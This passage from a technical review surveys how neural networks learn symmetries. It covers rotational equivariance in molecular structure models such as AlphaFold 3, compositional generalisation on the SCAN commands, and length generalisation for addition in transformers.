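The early drop took between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, often only minutes. It came after about the same number of steps whether Proteína trained on 225,000 protein structures or 200, which meant 53 passes through the smaller dataset but only a small part of one pass through the larger. The study's explanation is that consistency is an easier problem than the main task. Near the start of training, the part of the loss due to inconsistency has much more even curvature, so gradient descent can reduce it quickly in every direction.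 The share often rises afterwards because the network keeps improving at the main task while the inconsistency levels off.

EScAIP's figures are weak evidence about unconstrained networks in general, because all its internal features are invariant and only the last layer, which has separate weights for the three coordinate axes, can break the symmetry. If those three sets of weights were equal, the network would be exactly equivariant. Proteína resembles AlphaFold 3 more closely than EScAIP does. Proteína's inconsistency is largest when little noise remains, which fits the higher loss Frank and colleagues found near the end of generation.

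VoxMol learned to produce consistent outputs across rotations without learning consistent internal features. Its features for two rotations of one molecule had a median similarity of 0.64, on a scale where identical features score 1, compared with 0.58 for two different molecules. Nowara and colleagues suggest that the network learns separate, redundant descriptions for different orientations, which may be why it needs so many parameters.

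Equivariance could help more than the small share of the loss caused by inconsistency suggests. That share measures what test-time averaging could remove from a trained network, but a network constrained from the start might also learn the main task better, as seems to have happened with colliding objects. However, *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* notes that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower. If inconsistency accounts for only 2% of the loss, a slower network has to learn more per step to compensate.

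### Which symmetries transformers learn easily

AlphaFold 3 and Proteína both use transformers, and rotation seems to be a relatively easy symmetry for a transformer to learn. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* trained a small two-block transformer to classify three-dimensional point clouds from a limited number of transformed copies. The model needed few copies to learn shifts, rotations or changes of size individually. Combinations, such as rotations with shifts, were harder to learn on everyday objects. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching in one direction, were hardest, and accuracy stayed lower even with many copies.

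Attention gives a partial explanation. In the simplest case, the score between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $x_i^{\top}Bx_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. Rotating the points by $R$ turns this into

$$x_i^{\top}\,R\,B\,R^{\top}x_j .$$

If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, then $RBR^{\top}=B$ for every rotation $R$, and the scores do not change. The network therefore only has to learn one simple matrix to make attention invariant to all rotations. For general stretches and shears, only the zero matrix has this property. In trained transformers, the attention patterns stayed almost the same when the input was rotated.

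As with QM9 molecules, the transformer remained fairly accurate on rotations, shifts and changes of size larger than those in its training data.

AlphaFold 3 has to handle rotations and shifts together, which is one of the harder combinations. Moving every molecule's centre to the origin, as Frank and colleagues do, leaves only rotations to learn.

### Turning every input to a standard pose

Centring a molecule is a simple form of canonicalisation, which moves each input to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, list it among the main ways to obtain rotational equivariance, alongside group convolutions and features that rotate by fixed rules. Let $c(x)$ be the rotation that brings $x$ to its standard pose, and $h$ the ordinary network. The prediction is

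$$f(x) = c(x)^{-1}\,h\bigl(c(x)\,x\bigr).$$

Rotating the input by $g$ doesn't change its standard pose, so $h$ receives the same input and returns the same output. Only the final step differs. It turns the output back to the rotated orientation, so $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$. This makes $f$ exactly equivariant with almost no extra computation, provided the standard pose is unambiguous. Wang's method, for instance, failed when two principal axes were nearly equal.

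Canonicalisation protects against rotated inputs but does not necessarily reduce the data needed. In the least-squares example with 25 sets of four features, one can canonicalise each input by rotating all the sets together until the first set's largest feature in absolute value comes first. An ordinary fit to these inputs is exactly invariant, but it still estimates 100 weights from 400 examples, so its excess error stays at about 0.33. Full augmentation reduces the error to 0.07 because it also makes the weights within each set equal. Canonicalisation matches augmentation in the shifted version of the example, where only the first feature of each set is nonzero in training. An ordinary fit then estimates only 25 weights, and rotating each rotated input back to the training pose keeps the error at 0.07.

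Canonicalisation can need more data than augmentation because it makes the network consistent across rotated copies of one input without helping it recognise a pattern that appears at different angles in different inputs. The same group of atoms may point in different directions in two molecules, even after both have been turned to their standard poses. AlphaFold 2's frames largely avoid this problem because they amount to canonicalisation around each residue. Each frame is unambiguous because it is defined by three backbone atoms that don't lie on a line.

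A network can also learn to choose the pose. PointNet includes small subnetworks that predict a matrix to multiply the points by, and it can use them to undo rotations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, PointNet was much more accurate on rotated objects than DeepSets, a simpler network without these subnetworks. The transformer came close to PointNet without such a component, so it had little to gain from learned canonicalisation. The reliability of PointNet's chosen pose also depends on its training.

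If a network has already learned the symmetry approximately, canonicalising each input at test time removes the remaining inconsistency with one run per input. Unlike averaging, this does not generally reduce the error, because it uses only one of the predictions that averaging would combine.

### Errors that rotated copies cannot repair

Many molecules exist in left- and right-handed forms, which are mirror images that no rotation can turn into each other. The two forms can have very different effects in the body. Training on rotated copies shows the network the correct form at every angle but doesn't directly teach it that the other form is wrong, and adding mirrored copies with unchanged labels would teach it that both are right. Building rotational symmetry into the architecture doesn't ensure the correct handedness either. In AlphaFold 2, the correct handedness comes mainly from the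 loss, which penalises an atom on the wrong side of a residue's frame even if all its distances are right.

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the wrong handedness even though its input includes a reference structure with the correct one. Abramson and colleagues tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with bound small molecules. They generated 25 predictions for each protein and divided a prediction's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. The top-ranked prediction had the wrong handedness in 4.4% of cases. Because the penalty is so heavy, all 25 predictions in those cases probably had one fault or the other. Frank and colleagues also correct handedness as a separate step.

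AlphaFold 3 also produces structures with overlapping atoms, and in extreme cases it places entire protein chains on top of each other. After ranking, almost all the remaining overlaps occur in complexes with more than 2,000 residues and more than 100 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. AlphaFold 3 trains on pieces of at most 768 residues, nucleotides or single atoms, so the shift to much larger complexes may be part of the cause. The diffusion process also corrects such errors only late. Blopig's *Analyzing AlphaFold 3’s Diffusion Trajectory* finds that the physical energy of the provisional structures stays high for most of the process and drops sharply near the end.

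Conformer generation also got worse on larger molecules. Frank and colleagues trained on drug-like molecules averaging 44 atoms and tested on 102 molecules with more than 100 atoms each. The larger unconstrained model's median distance from generated to known conformers was 2.30 Å, compared with 0.39 Å on molecules like those in training. Some increase is expected because small errors in bond angles add up along a longer molecule. The smaller version of the model did worse, at 2.49 Å, so extra capacity helped a little.

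AlphaFold 3's diffusion module tended to generate false compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem with a different kind of augmentation. They added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier model that represents such regions as long loops, to the training data.

Other failures come from gaps in the known structures. Cereblon, a protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Like AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, whatever their orientation.

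Binding sites unlike any in the training data are probably the most important shift for drug discovery, and the PoseBusters results provide little evidence about them. Abramson and colleagues used a model trained only on structures released before those in the test set, but did not remove test proteins that resemble older ones. For small molecules chemically bonded to a protein, they tried keeping only proteins less than 40% similar to the training data. That left five groups of related structures, too few to measure accuracy reliably.

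## Sentences with new combinations and longer sums

Text has symmetries. For example, if someone replaces "walk" with "run" throughout an instruction, the correct response changes in the same way. Addition is similarly regular, because the rule for combining two digits is the same at every place in a number. A network that has not learned these regularities can fail on familiar words in new combinations, or on numbers longer than any in its training data.

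### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that each have one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct output for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The commands use 13 words, and the outputs use six actions.

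Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations on several splits of the commands into training and test sets.

| Test | Missing from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |
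| Length | outputs of more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

In the "jump" test, the network was trained on "jump" by itself and on commands such as "walk twice", but failed on "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because LTURN also appears in the outputs for other commands, such as "walk left". Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data improved accuracy on the remaining ones only gradually, to 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32.

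Loula and colleagues added another test in 2018, described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). The network is trained on commands containing "around left" and "opposite right", but never "around right", and then has to carry out commands such as "jump around right".

### Swapping fragments

*Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) makes new training examples by recombining old ones. The method treats two fragments as interchangeable everywhere if they appear in at least one identical context. For example, "walk" and "jump" can both stand alone as complete commands, so the method replaces "walk" with "jump" in longer commands. A fragment can include parts of both the command and its output, so WALK becomes JUMP in the output at the same time.

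For the "jump" test, this added only 395 examples to the original 12,620. A recurrent network's accuracy rose from 0% to 87% on "jump" and from 0% to 82% on "around right". The new examples included only 5% of the "jump" test commands and 1% of the "around right" ones, so most of the commands the network got right were ones it had not trained on.

The method depends on a few examples. Andreas notes that without the single-word commands "walk", "run" and "look", the method would produce no new uses of "jump", and accuracy would fall to zero. Its assumption is also false for real language. For instance, "record" can be a noun or a verb, which would lead the method to treat many other nouns and verbs as interchangeable. Andreas argues that such mistakes are acceptable if they do less harm than the shortage of data.

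### Building word swaps into a network

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, used a constrained architecture instead. Let $g$ replace each verb with the next one in the cycle walk, look, run, jump and back to walk, and do the same to the corresponding actions. Because the network is equivariant to $g$, once it has learned "run twice", it must also get "jump twice" right:

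$$f(\text{jump twice}) = g\,f(\text{run twice}) = g(\text{RUN RUN}) = \text{JUMP JUMP}.$$

Its layers work like the group convolutions for rotated images, with word swaps in place of rotations. The network reached 99.1% on the "jump" test. A version that swaps left and right reached 92.0% on "around right".

However, someone has to tell the network which words and actions belong to the cycle, and that information provides nearly all of the answer to the "jump" test. The constraint and the example "walk" → WALK together imply "jump" → JUMP, so the network doesn't need to train on "jump" by itself.

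The constraint also requires a lot of computation for large groups. According to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023), methods that make a pretrained language model equivariant to word swaps had to run through the entire group, which limited them to small groups. The paper proposes a design that needs less computation and tests it on a group of eight.

### The same symmetry as augmentation

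*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) presents LexSym, which uses word symmetry to create training data for ordinary networks. LexSym assigns each word a type, such as verb or colour, and records which symbols match in meaning, as "jump" matches JUMP. It then creates new examples by swapping two words of the same type, along with their matches. The swap leaves all the types and matches unchanged, so if these alone determine whether an output is correct, a correct example stays correct.

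LexSym learns which words match which output symbols from how often they occur together, and gives words the same type if they share a context. It doesn't need a list of verbs or a grammar.

Swapping matters because one-way replacement can make labels wrong. Suppose a picture contains one yellow and one green object, and the question is "how many yellow objects?" Changing yellow to green in both the picture and the question makes the correct answer two, but the label is still one. Akyürek and Andreas tested both methods on questions about pictures in which cubes and cylinders had exchanged the colours they had in training. Accuracy was 73.3% without augmentation, 84.4% with one-way replacement and 85.9% with swaps. On the standard version of the task, where the colours did not change, swaps lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 92.0%.

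Akyurek and Andreas (2023), in *LexSym*, added SCAN to the tests. The table compares its scores with those of the other methods.

| Method | Knowledge supplied | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | none | 0% | 0% |
| Fragment swapping | fragments that share a context are interchangeable | 87% | 82% |
| Word-equivariant network | a list of interchangeable words and their actions | 99.1% | 92.0% |
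| LexSym | words that share a context are interchangeable, along with their matches | 100% | 84% |

The number of commands that swaps can produce explains much of this pattern. No SCAN command has more than two verbs, so swapping "jump" with a verb that isn't already in the command always turns a "jump" command into a training command. Swaps can therefore produce every command in the "jump" test.

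Of the 4,476 commands the grammar gives in the "around right" test, 720 also contain "around left". Swapping left and right in one of these gives another command that contains "around right", so no swap of a training command can produce it. Swaps can produce the other 84% of the test commands, and LexSym also scored 84%. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the network failed on nearly all the commands that swaps could not produce. Gordon and colleagues' network must have got at least half of these right to reach 92%.

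*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a network that applies swaps more flexibly than earlier equivariant networks. It can generalise from one command to exponentially many others, whereas the earlier networks could generalise to only a constant number.

Word swaps never make a command longer, so they don't help with the length test. Gordon and colleagues' network scored 15.9% on it, no better than Lake and Baroni's best ordinary network.

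### Harder combinations

Another SCAN test, MCD2, uses similar words in training and testing but makes their combinations as different as possible. Wizwand's leaderboard *Semantic Parsing on SCAN (MCD2)* lists 30.8% for LexSym and 25.5% for fragment swapping, compared with 11.9% for an ordinary recurrent network. CGPS, a specialised architecture, scored 83.2% on "around right" but only 1.7% on MCD2.

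Swapping longer pieces works much better. In *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treat two pieces as interchangeable if their first words belong to the same class and their last words do too. An earlier version of this method scored 72.9% on MCD2. They prove that their augmentation is equivalent to adding a penalty that encourages the network to interpret a piece the same way in every context, similar to the inconsistency penalty in the least-squares example.

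Good results on SCAN don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) found that pretraining on ordinary text significantly improved results on a more complex task, translating questions into database queries, but architectures designed for SCAN did not. It also cites largely negative results for fragment swapping on another task. Akyürek and Andreas had more success with LexSym, which raised accuracy from 66% to 81% on COGS, a test that uses English sentences. But methods designed for this kind of task reached 98–99%.

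### Training on a stream of new grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer and changed its training data. Each training episode used a newly generated grammar. The network received a few instructions with their correct outputs and had to carry out new instructions in the same invented language. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, the network could not rely on memorised definitions and had to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them.

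Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who saw 14 examples that paired nonsense words with coloured circles and then answered 10 new questions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network was partly designed to resemble people, because some of its training answers contained typical human mistakes, such as translating each word separately.

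For SCAN, the episodes reassigned words to actions, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in the next. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out that this also teaches the network verb equivariance. The network did very well on new word combinations but got every command in the length test wrong, which is unsurprising because the method only reassigns words.

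### Word combinations in larger models

Large language models have since surpassed the original SCAN scores. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 a prompt with 14 examples that showed how to split a command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. The model reached at least 99% accuracy on every SCAN split, including length. It reached only 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning. The model's weights did not change, so the difference came from the method shown in the prompt.

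SCAN is a poor test of generalisation for current models. Its commands and their correct outputs have been public since 2017, so a model may have trained on them. A model that writes code can also implement SCAN's small grammar as a program.

More recent work studies how much variety a model needs. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* measures how evenly the parts of a command are distributed in the training data. The measure is entropy,

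$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of each possibility. Eight equally common verbs give 3 bits, and a single verb gives 0. Accuracy rose with entropy in several popular architectures, and at high entropy a model could succeed without any built-in knowledge of word symmetry. This agrees with the gradual improvement that Lake and Baroni saw when they added "jump" commands. It also suggests that built-in symmetry matters most when the training data show a word in very few contexts.

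Augmentation can also improve a prompt. Li, Jiang and colleagues recombined example sentences, used the language model's own feedback to select the most useful ones, and put those in the prompt. In experiments with LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, which are much weaker than current models, this improved on earlier methods by up to 8.8% on a version of COGS.

### Why longer sums are difficult

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits of two numbers at place $i$, counted from the right, and let $c_i$ be the carry, with $c_1=0$. Column addition repeats one rule:

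$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor .$$

A program that follows this rule works for numbers of any length. A transformer that receives each digit as a token has to learn the rule from examples, and it usually needs position labels to represent the order of the digits. If it learns a separate label for every position, longer sums contain labels it has never trained on. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) trained such a network on numbers of up to five digits, and its accuracy dropped drastically at six. Augmented data that reflected the symmetries of addition did not solve the problem.

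The network also has to identify which digits to add together. In a sum of two $n$-digit numbers, corresponding digits are $n+1$ places apart, so the 6 and the 1 in "675+163" are four places apart. A network that learns the distances in short sums will therefore use the wrong positions in longer ones.

Many experiments write every number backwards, so that $576+361=937$ becomes $675+163=739$. The network then produces the units first and can work out each carry before it needs it, but it still has to match up the digits.

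### Randomised position labels

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) changes the position labels during training:

1. Choose a maximum label well above the length of any input that the network will meet in use.
2. For each training input, draw as many different labels as it has tokens.
3. Sort the labels and assign them in order.

A five-token input might receive the position labels 12, 90, 91, 740 and 1,803. The labels are still in order, so the correct answer doesn't change. Over many examples, the network trains on the whole range of labels, so a longer input doesn't contain unfamiliar ones. This augments the position labels without requiring longer training examples. Across 15 algorithmic tasks, networks trained this way on inputs of up to 40 tokens were on average 12 percentage points more accurate on inputs of up to 500 tokens.

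Random labels preserve the order of the digits but not the distances between them, so they don't show the network which digits to add. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) therefore combined random labels with relative positions, reversed numbers and a letter before each digit. Digits that should be added together have the same letter, as in "a6b7c5+a1b6c3". After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, the best network added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy.

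Other runs with the same method did much worse. Training loss was almost zero in all ten runs, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely.

### Building in the structure of addition

Relative positions make attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. This lets a network apply the same rule at different places in a number, much as a convolution uses the same filter across an image. Jelassi and colleagues found in 2023 that relative positions let networks add 15-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to five digits.

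In principle, an architecture of this kind can add numbers of any length. *ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that converts a program into transformer weights without training. Its addition program uses relative positions and applies the same layer $N+2$ times for numbers of up to $N$ digits. The resulting network was right on every tested sum of 1 to 50 digits. Training might still not produce such weights, and with ordinary transformers it usually doesn't.

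*Position Coupling* (Cho et al., 2024) addresses the matching problem by giving the units digits of both numbers and of the answer one position label, the tens digits another, and so on. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, a one-layer transformer added 200-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Although the method builds in the alignment, it still uses augmentation. Cho and colleagues started the labels at a random value in each training example, because the higher labels would otherwise never have appeared in training.

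Repeating the same layers also helps. McLeish and colleagues, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), used a similar digit alignment and trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. With repeated layers, accuracy on longer sums, including sums of up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. Sharing weights between layers saves parameters, but each repetition takes as much computation as a separate layer.

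| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longer sums tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned label for each position | 5 digits | 6 digits | accuracy drops drastically |
| No position labels | 10 digits | 11 digits | generalises by one digit |
| Relative positions | 5 digits | 15 digits | generalises |
| Random labels, relative positions, reversed numbers and letters | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% in the best run |
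| Digit-aligned positions | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% |
| Digit-aligned positions and repeated layers | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% |

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports the result without position labels in its review of earlier experiments. The experiments used different networks and number formats, so the table can't give a precise ranking. But the networks that generalised furthest all had either position labels or letters in the text to show which digits belong together.

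Requiring every digit of a sum to be correct is also a strict test. If a network gets 99.9% of digits right and its errors are independent, it gets only about 90% of 100-digit answers completely right. To get 99% of those answers right, it needs to get about 99.99% of digits right.

A design that suits one kind of length, such as the number of digits, may not suit another, such as how many numbers are added. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) varied both. It used several levels of position labels and had the network write out intermediate results. Its networks handled sums with two to three times as many numbers, and two to three times as many digits, as in training. The paper also reviews a network with repeated layers that generalised from 11 to only 16 binary digits, apparently in multiplication.

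### When success is provable

As with the cat-and-dog photographs, rules that agree on every training example can disagree on longer sums. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* cites a proof that length generalisation is generally impossible without extra information, such as the symmetries of the task.

Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with digit-aligned positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its internal features. No one-layer transformer can solve the whole task without position information. These results concern what the networks can represent and do not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

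Researchers have also studied when training on short inputs is enough for a transformer to handle longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang and colleagues identify tasks on which an idealised learner that prefers simple transformers will generalise to all lengths if its training inputs are long enough. Izzo and colleagues estimate how long those inputs must be in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They argue that a transformer generalises to longer inputs if everything it does internally on them can be reproduced with shorter ones. Real training does not follow the idealised procedure exactly, so these theorems don't guarantee that a particular trained network will generalise.

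### Self-generated examples and current language models

Another way to reach longer sums is to add them to the training data gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a standard transformer on short sums, had it answer slightly longer ones, added its answers to the training data, and repeated the process. The transformer progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit sums without any change to its architecture or position labels.

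This form of augmentation uses labels that the network itself produces. It needs no correct answers for longer sums, but it requires many rounds of training, and a mistake in one round can spread to the next. Lee and colleagues found that filtering out wrong answers can greatly speed up progress on some tasks.

Digit alignment also matters in large language models, which often read several digits as one token. A model that groups digits in threes from the left reads 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 as 234 and 567, so the groups represent different places in the two numbers. In *Tokenization Counts* (2024), Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at addition when the numbers were written with commas, which group the digits from the right.

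*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested language models on long running totals. The models were given a plan and all the values they needed, so they only had to look up numbers and add them. Larger models completed more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model became more likely to make mistakes when the text contained its earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect and could carry out much longer tasks.

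A current language model that can run code can avoid most of the problem with longer sums by using an ordinary addition program. The program adds numbers of any length exactly, as long as they fit in memory, but the model still has to copy the digits into it correctly.
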